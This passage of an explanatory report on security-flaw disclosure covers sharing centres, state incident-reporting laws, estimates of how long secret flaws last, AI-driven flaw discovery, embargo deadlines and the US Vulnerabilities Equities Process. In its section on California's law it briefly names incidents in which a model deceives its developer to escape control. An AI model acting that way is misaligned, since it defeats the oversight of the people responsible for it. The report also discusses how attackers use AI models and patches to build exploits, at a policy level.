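In the United States, many organisations share information about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres, each of which serves one sector, such as banking, health or water. If a hospital finds a suspicious login from an unfamiliar address, it can send the address and time to the health sector's centre, whose analysts remove the hospital's name, compare the report with others and alert the other members. A second hospital can block the address the same afternoon. Members are more willing to admit a break-in when neither patients nor competitors will read about it.

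Coloured labels show how widely recipients may share a document. A red label limits it to the people in the exchange, amber to their organisations and sometimes their clients, and green to the wider security community. The FBI labelled its November alert on Artex "clear", which means it can go to anyone.

The organisations that most need help may not be able to take part in private sharing. Smaller ones often have nobody to read the alerts, and some can't afford to join. A centre for state and local governments began charging for membership after the federal government stopped funding it in September 2025. Private sharing is also hard for outsiders to judge. Klein said Anthropic had shared its indicators, but the public can't tell how many organisations received them or whether anyone found an intruder as a result.

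Company lawyers worry that sharing could lead to lawsuits. Congress addressed this with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects a company from being sued for sharing signs of an attack if it follows the law's rules, which include first removing personal information unrelated to the threat. The law also exempts this kind of sharing from antitrust rules and prevents the government from releasing the shared information in response to freedom of information requests.

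These protections expired on 1 October 2025. Congress revived them that November until the end of January 2026, then extended them to 30 September 2026. A company that shares indicators after that date has the same protection only if Congress has renewed the law again. Short extensions are a poor basis for sharing agreements, because a hospital's lawyers may take longer to review one than the protection is due to last.

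Even when it is in force, the law is an imperfect fit for AI companies. An attacker's internet address is clearly a sign of a threat. A full record of the attacker's conversation with a model may be more informative, but it can contain stolen personal data that the company would have to remove before sharing the rest.

### Mandatory reports to state governments

All the AI companies' reports described so far were largely voluntary, so a company could have left out an embarrassing incident. Two states now require the developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents:

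| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Published | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 | Annual reports by a new state office |

California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It exempts individual reports from its public records law, and neither state has to publish them.

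Both laws cover "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category than the name suggests. In California, these are mainly incidents in which someone dies or is injured, or a model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape control also count, but only if they happen outside testing and make a catastrophe materially more likely.

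GTG-1002's campaign would probably not have qualified, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The four test incidents that Anthropic disclosed probably wouldn't have either. If a break-in did qualify, California's emergency officials would know within 15 days. But a hospital with the same weakness might have to wait for an anonymised summary, unless the company or an agency chose to warn it sooner.

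## How long a secret lasts

A hospital waiting for an anonymised summary is safe only if attackers don't learn of its weakness first. The same is true of router owners during an embargo, and of everyone who relies on an encryption algorithm that a government secretly knows how to break. Secrets like these end through a leak or through rediscovery, when someone else finds the same thing independently.

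People who favour openness tend to expect secrets to come out soon, while people who favour secrecy expect them to last for years. An official who thinks a secret will last ten years can reasonably stay quiet while everyone replaces a weak algorithm, but if it will last only ten months, her silence mostly keeps defenders uninformed. The case for giving defenders early access depends on the same estimate.

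### A simple model

If each secret has the same chance, r, of ending in any year, its chance of surviving one year is 1 − r, and its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t. If r is 10%, 90 of 100 secrets remain after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three.

Rediscovery and leaks both contribute to r, the chance that a secret gets out within a year. If a secret has a 10% chance of being rediscovered that year and an independent 5% chance of leaking, its chance of lasting the year is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so r is 14.5%.

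The model assumes that all secrets are equally hard to find, that the risk of exposure stays the same from year to year, and that the exposure of one secret doesn't affect how long others last. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the model is good enough for comparing published estimates.

### RAND's two answers

The best-known low estimate is from RAND, an American research organisation. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. They reported that other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year. At that rate, about 84 of 100 secrets would last three years.

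The same study's survival data are less reassuring. Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 exploits with known discovery dates, all either still secret or made public through someone else's work. They estimated that 79% stayed secret for at least one year, 71% for two and 63% for three. A steady loss of about 13.5% a year fits these data reasonably well.

The two rates probably differ because they describe different groups of exploits. The 5.7% is the median of yearly snapshots of the whole stockpile, including exploits for abandoned software and for flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code. The survival data exclude both kinds, which makes the 13.5% rate somewhat too high, because some of the accidentally removed flaws had been secret for years. The best figure for exploits in working software is therefore probably between 5.7% and 13.5%, and the estimate of 84 survivors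 is at the high end.

The exploits also varied widely in how long they stayed secret. About a quarter became public within 18 months, and Ablon and Bogart expected another quarter to last more than nine and a half years. They checked whether the type of flaw, the operating system or public source code predicted a long life and found no statistically significant effect, though the sample may have been too small to show one. On this evidence, an agency would have had trouble telling which exploits were safe to keep secret.

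### The corrected Harvard estimate

*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) announced a study that Schneier had written with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris at Harvard. The study gave a higher estimate, that two or more parties independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. At 20%, about 51 of 100 secrets would survive three years. People still quote this estimate, although the three have since revised it.

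Three months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris corrected their data in *Taking Stock* (2017). Some duplicate reports in the bug database for Google's Chrome browser were not independent rediscoveries, because Google's testing software had generated both reports or one person had reported the same flaw twice. After checking the records by hand, the researchers counted 340 rediscoveries among 2,679 serious flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system.

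Only 3.5% of flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, were recorded as found independently by more than one party, but the true share is probably higher. Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

If each estimate is treated as a yearly rate, the model gives these results:

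| Estimate | Yearly rate | Secrets left after 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, stockpile | 5.7% | 84 of 100 | 56 |
| Herr and colleagues, corrected | 12.7% | 67 | 26 |
| Ablon and Bogart, survival data | 13.5% | 65 | 23 |
| Harvard study before correction, upper figure | 20% | 51 | 11 |

The two middle rows agree partly by coincidence. Herr and colleagues could count a rediscovery only if the second report arrived before the patch, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public, so their 12.7% is not a true yearly rate. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were reported a second time within a month. At that pace, the total after a year would have been about 58%, but the researchers recorded 10.2%. The slowdown probably came partly from patches ending the count and partly from people finding the easiest flaws first, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

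The types of flaw also differ. People report all sorts of flaws to software makers, including easy ones, while RAND's group chose flaws that would be useful in real operations. Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of reports in its most serious category were duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

### What the 2017 studies could not count

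Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often hostile agencies secretly find them.

Some people who sold exploits thought RAND's estimate of their average lifespan, 6.9 years, was too long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that supplied zero-days, who thought the average was closer to one year and the maximum about three. His experience may reflect the kind of exploits he dealt in. RAND's group had bought nine exploits from outsiders, and the seven that became public had lasted about 1.4 years on average. A seller also knows the secret and may have told other buyers.

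The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers happened to rewrite the code. Such a rewrite is a loss for a spy agency but doesn't harm users who install the new version. An exploit can therefore stop working long before the vulnerability it uses becomes public.

More importantly for today, both datasets end by 2017, so the people searching had automated testing tools but no AI model that could read a whole program and explain what was wrong with it. The rates therefore measure how often human experts duplicated each other's work when there were few of them and their time was expensive.

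### Two secrets in cryptography

The rates for software flaws may not apply to a weakness in an encryption algorithm, where the secret is a mathematical idea. There are too few known cases to calculate a rate, but two from the 1970s are instructive.

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle send each other secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret. Diffie and Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and researchers at MIT described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in 1977. GCHQ's lead lasted about six years for the general idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. The agency didn't reveal its earlier work until 1997.

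Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by studying how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result, stayed secret for about sixteen years. IBM researchers and the NSA knew about it by 1974, when IBM was designing the cipher that became the US government's standard. IBM agreed to keep it secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered the method independently and published it around 1990.

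IBM had strengthened its cipher against differential cryptanalysis, which protected the cipher's users without their knowing. Because the attack was secret, other designers did not know to defend against it. In 1987 a Japanese company published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very vulnerable to the attack.

At a yearly rate of 13.5%, about one secret in ten would last sixteen years, so the IBM case is unusual but not very surprising. The histories also leave out any older secrets that nobody has rediscovered. The rate depends on how many capable people are looking. Hardly anyone outside governments and a few companies studied ciphers in 1974, but by the late 1980s the subject had become an active academic field. Building that field took more than a decade, whereas a company can give millions of people a more capable AI model in a day.

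### When many people use the same tools

In early 2026, maintainers of open-source software noticed a rise in security reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said its security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he said the list was also getting duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which "never happened before".

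Other projects saw the same thing. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting identical flaws within the embargo period. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is more than twice the rate Herr and colleagues found, though it is a rough figure for one project.

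Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quoted new Linux documentation saying that several researchers tend to find the same bugs at once when they use AI, "often on the same day." According to Tom's Hardware, Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everybody's time. The project now asks people to treat them as public and report them directly to the relevant maintainers.

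This is probably too strong as a general rule. If Bagnall's estimate is right, about two-thirds of Samba's valid bugs had still been reported only once. Far more people also search for flaws in Linux and Samba than in the software of an old router. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find should stay secret longer than one that a commercially available tool can find.

Same-day reports show that the simple model's constant rate describes AI searches poorly. When thousands of people use the same model, many may find a flaw within its reach at almost the same time, while a slightly harder flaw may stay hidden from all of them until a better model comes out. Secrets would then end in batches after each major release. If the yearly rate rose from 10% to 30% and then to 60%, only about 25 of 100 secrets would survive for three years, compared with 73 at a steady 10%. An official who keeps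 a weakness secret should therefore reconsider the decision whenever a much more capable model appears, rather than on a fixed date.

The most relevant evidence for encryption is a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI said that both had found weaknesses "in recent months". They didn't say that they had found the same ones. Suppose they had, and the second discovery came within six months of the first. Rediscovery that soon would have had about a 3% chance if the yearly chance were 5.7%, but would have been more likely than not if the yearly chance were 80%. It would therefore be good evidence that the 2017 rates are far too low for this kind of secret. If the two companies found different weaknesses, the evidence is much weaker, although it would still suggest that there are several to find. Outsiders can't do the calculation properly without the exact dates.

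### What smaller models can find

If only the best models can find a flaw, their developers can influence how long it stays secret. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, tested whether finding flaws requires the best models soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISLE sells a competing system for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers think they don't need Anthropic's model.

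In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models some of the code in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder, and only one model explained it in full. That model was open-weight, so anyone could download it.

But Fort had shown the smaller models where to look by giving them one relevant piece of code and some helpful context, while Mythos Preview had searched very large programs. Many of the smaller models also raised false alarms. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one recognised in every run that the flaw was gone. A model that reports a flaw in almost everything will report the real flaws too, but the user won't know which reports to believe.

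In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the objection with a simple program that had cheap models examine code one file at a time and then review their own findings. He ran six models three times each on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Two models found the flaw every time, and the other four each found it at least once. False alarms on the repaired file almost disappeared.

Fort knew that the file in this test contained a flaw. A scan of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, is better evidence because nobody had told the model where to look. The scan covered about 35,000 files and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed by the time he wrote. The model fees for all of this work were less than $100.

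Fort acknowledged that the method would miss a lot. It reliably found only a handful of fifteen OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had discovered with its full system. An outsider, clearbluejar, also tried to repeat the FreeBSD result in *System Over Model, Tested*, running Fort's program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both models at first seemed to miss the flaw.

These experiments suggest that many flaws of familiar types won't stay secret for long, even if the best models remain restricted. They provide less evidence about exploits. The models Fort tested could discuss how someone might attack FreeBSD, but none proposed the most inventive step in Mythos Preview's exploit, and he didn't test whether the approaches they did propose would work. A working exploit may therefore stay secret for longer than the flaw it uses.

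Even this advantage is temporary, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading restricted ones. Once an open-weight model can find a particular flaw, the model's developer can't see who is using it to search or take it back. The gap may be larger or smaller for breaking encryption than for general ability. If it were six months and replacing an algorithm took four years, the flaw would have to stay secret for three and a half years while anyone with enough computing power could search for it.

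### Leaks

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The following April it released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files so the attackers could demand payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

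RAND published its study two months before WannaCry. None of the exploit developers its researchers interviewed thought a leak had exposed any of their exploits, though the developers didn't know what their customers did with them. Herr and colleagues noted that outsiders had discovered only one of five serious flaws in the NSA leak before the leak occurred. A study that counted only rediscoveries would have treated the other four as still secret.

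Leaks are more dangerous than rediscovery for two reasons. Someone who steals an exploit may be able to use it that day, whereas someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to work out how to use it. A thief can also take a whole collection at once. Suppose an agency keeps 100 exploits in one archive that has a 5% chance of theft each year. It will lose an average of five a year, but it will usually lose none and occasionally lose all 100. The agency could therefore learn very little about the archive's security from several years without a theft.

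Sharing a secret with more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Those are roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing before and after its June expansion. Most of Anthropic's partners were searching their own products, so they didn't all know the same flaws, but they all had access to the same model.

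In 2026 there were reports of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. A company can cut off intruders like these, but someone who copied the model's files could keep using it indefinitely. Stealing the files is therefore much worse than misusing an account, and a company that restricts a model has to protect against both.

Resale is a more ordinary way around the restrictions, and some of the attackers in the NCSC's November warning used it. It lets someone who would fail an identity check work through another person's account. As a result, some attackers will get access to a restricted model well before an open-weight model catches up. The restrictions are still useful, because the developer can watch what the account does and block some requests.

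### Why announcing a secret shortens its life

Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced developer who hears that a particular library contains a bug can often find it from that hint alone. Many researchers therefore avoid even hypothetical remarks about where they have been looking. Published flaws can also lead people to undiscovered ones nearby. Herr and colleagues describe two researchers who had repeatedly reported flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone who followed their work for a few months would have concluded that there were probably more to find.

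Suppose an attacker can run an AI model 100 times and has 50 libraries to choose from. One library contains a valuable flaw, and each run on that library has a 2% chance of finding it. If the attacker divides the runs equally, the flawed library gets two, and the chance of success is about 4%. If someone announces which library is affected, the attacker can use all 100 runs on it, and the chance rises to about 87%. The announcement makes the same 100 runs about twenty times as likely to succeed, even though it doesn't explain the flaw.

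News that a secret exists can help others find it, even without any hint of where to look, because it gives them a reason to persist, as Anthropic's model did with AES. A foreign agency whose own search has failed for three months might give up. If it hears that two American companies have succeeded, it has good reason to fund another three months.

The harm an announcement does depends on what people already expected. Everyone assumes that large programs contain undiscovered flaws, so a total count like Anthropic's reveals little. But public-key encryption relies on only a few mathematical problems, so even a vague statement that some of it is weak narrows the search to a short list.

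The rates in the 2017 studies mostly come from secrets that nobody had announced, so they are probably too low for the December weaknesses. US agencies have about four years to protect key agreement in their most important systems. Of 100 secrets, 79 would last that long at a rate of 5.7% a year, but only about six would at 50% a year.

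## Whether fixes or attacks come first after publication

Even when a secret won't last long, the people who hold it can choose when to publish. Publication helps software makers and users fix a flaw but also helps attackers exploit it, so the effect on safety depends on who acts faster.

### The period of exposure

A user is exposed from the time attackers can use a flaw until the user installs the fix. Publication can make both events happen sooner.

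Suppose a router maker has a missing length check in software it wrote itself, and is in no hurry to fix it. If the researcher who found the flaw stays silent, owners will install an update on day 230. If she publishes on day 90, the embarrassed maker works faster and owners install the update on day 150, but attackers who read her report have a working exploit by day 95. The result depends on whether a criminal gang had already found the flaw, say on day 30:

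| | Attackers can use the flaw | Owners install the fix | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang knows, researcher silent | Day 30 | Day 230 | 200 days |
| Gang knows, researcher publishes | Day 30 | Day 150 | 120 days |
| Nobody else knows, researcher silent | Not before the fix | Day 230 | None |
| Nobody else knows, researcher publishes | Day 95 | Day 150 | 55 days |

Publication shortens the exposure by 80 days if the gang already knows about the flaw and lengthens it by 55 days if nobody does. If p is the chance that the gang knows, the expected exposure is 200p days with silence and 120p + 55(1 − p) days with publication, so publication is better when p is above about 41%. If owners installed the update within 20 days of publication instead of 60, publication would be better when p was above about 11%. The rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues measured before AI (12.7%) and Bagnall's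 rough estimate for Samba (a third) are both between 11% and 41%, so whether publishing is a good idea could depend on how quickly owners install the update.

The number of days routers are exposed doesn't account for the number of attackers. One gang that chooses its victims carefully for 200 days may do less damage than hundreds of criminals in 55 days. Setting a publication deadline in advance is meant to avoid having to choose between these outcomes. If the threat of publication gets the update onto routers by day 85, they are exposed for 55 days if the gang knows about the flaw and not at all if it doesn't.

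### What researchers measured before AI

In the 2000s Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how publishing flaws affects software makers and attackers. They concluded from theoretical work that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a well-chosen deadline can push makers to deliver patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang then tested the effect on makers, using records from a commercial database and from CERT, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. In the version of the study published in 2010, they found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, raising a maker's daily chance of finishing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

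Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attackers using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic for nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for known patterns of attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. They found attacks on only 44 of the flaws.

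In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per decoy per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw added about 0.25, though the margin of error includes zero. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch accompanied the announcement, and 40 days after when none did. Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers learn how to build exploits from the patches themselves.

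The sizes of these effects are uncertain, and one changes direction depending on the method. When the researchers also adjusted for the date and the decoys' location, a patch for a public flaw was associated with 0.17 more attacks a day rather than fewer. When they accounted for the time since the patch appeared, they again found a large drop in attacks. The decoys also couldn't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and the sample included no flaws that stayed secret permanently. The study is decent evidence that attackers learn from both publication and patches, but its figures are too unstable for setting a deadline.

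A later study from before AI, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure made attacks happen sooner but did not change their total number. Earlier attacks are still harmful because fewer users have installed the fix by then. The effect was larger in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers chose times when security staff were overloaded. Almost all of 2026 has been such a period.

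### Fixes for the flaws Anthropic found

Some of the best recent figures on how quickly people respond to reports come from Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which was separate from the work of its Glasswing partners. Anthropic published a count for each stage up to 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, any severity | 23,019 |
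| High or critical in the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and high or critical in the reviewers' rating | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Of those, fixed | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws were serious as often as the checked ones, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. The 530 reported flaws included 175 that only the model had rated, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a human check. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

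Only 14% of the reported serious flaws had a fix by 22 May, but many of the reports were recent and their 90-day deadlines were not yet close. Anthropic's count also missed some fixes, because maintainers sometimes release them without an announcement.

Maintainers were also short of time. They were already sorting through a flood of poor reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the other 455 would take.

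Later counts cover flaws of every severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97, or 6%. By 2 November, the share with known fixes had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The comparison is approximate, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November and the May figure may still include some.

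Even the 12% figure overstates how many users were safe, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the project releases a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it.

Slower reporting would make a maintainer's work more manageable, but unreported flaws would remain in the software. Suppose a project can fix one flaw a day and Anthropic has found 60. If Anthropic reports them all at once with a 30-day deadline, half will become public without a fix. If it reports one a day, the maintainer can fix each in time, but the last will go unreported for two months, during which the maintainer can't fix it and someone else may find it. Because the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report, slower reporting effectively lengthens the embargo. The maintainer also can't prioritize the most dangerous flaws without seeing the whole list.

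### From a published fix to a working exploit

An attacker can learn about a flaw by comparing the old version of a program with the new one. In the compression library, the comparison would show the added length check, and the attacker could test exploits on the old version until one worked. If the maker releases the program without its source code, the attacker first has to translate the program back into readable code.

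AI models can help with every step of this work. They can read the changed code, explain what the change prevents, write a test file and correct it after each failure. Mythos Preview repeatedly turned known flaws into exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test. Open-source projects have an additional problem, because programmers often add a fix to the public code days before releasing it to users. An attacker who watches the code can start work before any user can install the update.

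Attackers were getting faster before AI could do much of this work. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reported that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, which sets out Project Zero's new rules, now treats zero as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of the time an attacker needs after a patch. She gives no timings to support this judgement. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for flaws that attackers have to combine with several others, but it is sensible for a hospital deciding how quickly to install updates. If attackers need no time, each user is exposed from the release of the fix, if not earlier, until they install it.

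Cheaper exploits also give attackers a reason to pursue the last few users who haven't updated. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker who pays a fixed cost to get an exploit and then profits from each successful break-in. If the exploit costs $10,000 and each break-in is worth $50, the attacker needs 200 break-ins to recover the cost. If AI reduces the cost to $100, two are enough. An old product with only a few users left may therefore now be worth attacking.

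### Announcing that a flaw exists

In 2025, Project Zero ran a trial of early notices that name the product but give no technical details. It hoped that companies that build other people's software into their own products would then adopt fixes sooner. Willis thought that makers whose code nobody else builds on would get unwelcome attention for little benefit, but that they accounted for a minority of the team's reports.

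In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on makers but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products.

Project Zero's public record gives Google's competitors less reason to complain than one might expect. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were still unfixed after their 90-day deadline. Five were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest two had gone more than seven months without a fix.

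The same list can't show whether the notices achieved their purpose, because the date on which a fix first reached a user's device was unknown for 46 of the 57 flaws that makers had dealt with. The notices may also be more useful to attackers than they were in 2025. The list included about 30 reports of unfixed flaws in Apple's image-handling software, which gives anyone with an AI model and money to spend on searching a strong hint about where to look. But attackers already knew that image software was a good target, so the most capable ones probably learned little from the notices.

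### Shorter or longer embargoes

Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026, three days apart. They argued that attackers are now more likely to learn of a flaw during the embargo, and Anthropic added in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that AI can speed up repairs.

Project Zero now publishes a fixed number of days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. This changes the outcome for quick and slow makers in different ways:

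| Project Zero's policy | Details published if the fix comes on day 40 | If it comes on day 80 |
|---|---|---|
| "90+30", from 2021 | Day 70 | Day 110 |
| "Full 90", from 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| "Full 60", from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| "Full 30", from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For now, a maker that finishes its fix on day 40 gets 20 more days before publication than under the old rule, and a slow maker gets 20 fewer. By 2028, the details would be published before either maker had a fix.

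One reason for the fixed date is the number of reports. Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over whether each one counts as fixed. She also rejects longer deadlines for less severe flaws, arguing that a flaw's severity doesn't change the chance that attackers will find it. Her argument seems too strong, since attackers look hardest for the flaws most useful to them.

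The makers that Project Zero consulted objected to an immediate change. They feared that attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their repair process. They also warned that engineers would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by people who set longer deadlines, and that a company with no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the change in over 14 months.

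Its own list suggests that the concern is justified. Of the 57 flaws that makers had dealt with, 38 took more than 30 days and 21 took more than 60. If "Full 30" had applied and the makers had worked no faster, Project Zero would have published two-thirds of them before a fix existed. The makers would probably have worked somewhat faster, since Arora and colleagues found that disclosure speeds up patches, but nobody has tested whether cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 has a similar effect.

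Anthropic has been more flexible. From January, it may give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. In November, it acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its existing 90-day deadline unpublished, and gave those maintainers another 30 days. The extra time helped overworked volunteers, but a deadline that often slips puts less pressure on a company that could afford to fix its software.

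The two organisations also disagree about what to do after a fix is released. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before giving full technical details, but Silvanovich argues that waiting creates "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can work out the details from the patch. She is probably right about capable attackers with good models. The wait may still hinder less capable attackers, but it also deprives defenders of details that would help them detect attacks on systems they haven't updated yet.

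Shorter embargoes suit companies that have paid engineers and can update their users' software automatically. For a volunteer project with a hundred unfixed reports, a shorter deadline mostly means that more flaws become public without a fix, unless someone helps fix them. Anthropic includes a proposed patch in its reports where it can. In June about 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched Akrites, a shared team to handle security reports for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

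### Equipment that nobody updates

A controller that runs a water company's pumps may stay in use for 15 years or more. The company can update it only when stopping the pumps is safe, and the manufacturer may have gone out of business. If someone publishes a flaw in a controller like this, the company may remain exposed until it replaces the controller.

Secrecy has little chance of lasting that long. If 12.7% of the remaining secrets came out each year, about 13 of 100 would survive 15 years. If the rate were a third, fewer than one would. Attackers also keep using old flaws. When they tried patched flaws on the decoys in 2002 and 2003, the patches had been out for about two years on average.

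Fixing shared software creates a further conflict. If the controller contains the compression library, attackers can learn from the volunteers' fix how to exploit every device that still has the old copy. Withholding the fix would protect those devices for a while but leave millions of people who install updates exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. The volunteers are right to release it, although the water company may be worse off.

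Both new disclosure policies allow for such cases. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the maker when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a technical standard. Project Zero has made rare exceptions for hardware, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in many processors. Extra time only postpones the problem if nobody will eventually fix or replace the equipment, as with a controller whose maker has closed.

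Silvanovich advises makers to prepare protections that don't depend on a patch, since attackers may find a flaw first. The water company could disconnect the controller from the internet, turn off the function that accepts compressed files, or put a second device in front of it to block files with a false length. To respond to a particular flaw in any of these ways, the company has to know which equipment is affected and which function to protect. A warning that specific would also help an attacker use an AI model to search for the flaw. Disconnecting the controller is the safest precaution to recommend publicly, because it also protects against undiscovered flaws and gives attackers no hint where to look.

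## Who decides, who is left out and who can check

People who withhold knowledge of a security flaw gain power by doing so, even when they have good reasons. For example, a water company can protect its pumps only if someone who knows about the flaw in its controllers decides to warn it. That person may work for an AI company or an intelligence agency, and the water company usually won't learn that anyone had this choice.

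### How US agencies decide whether to report a flaw

When an American agency finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and police work. It is supposed to decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010. "Equities" is government jargon for what each agency has at stake.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how U.S. agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that knows of a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other members of a review board. They then have five days to explain how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. Members include the CIA, the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, which all break into systems, and the departments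 of Homeland Security, Energy and State. If they can't agree, they vote. If an agency argues for secrecy and loses, it has seven business days to disclose the flaw. If the board votes to withhold the flaw, members reconsider every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using it.

The board weighs how dangerous the flaw is, how useful it would be to the government, and the likely effects on relations with companies and with other countries, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported. Under the current charter, from 2017, the board should favour disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

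Suppose the NSA finds the missing length check in the compression library, and a foreign ministry uses one of the affected routers. The board would have to estimate how many American hospitals and banks also depend on the library. Katie Moussouris, a security executive formerly at Microsoft, doubts the board could do this. Even Microsoft struggles to work out how many other products contain its code, and the volunteers who wrote the library have no list of users.

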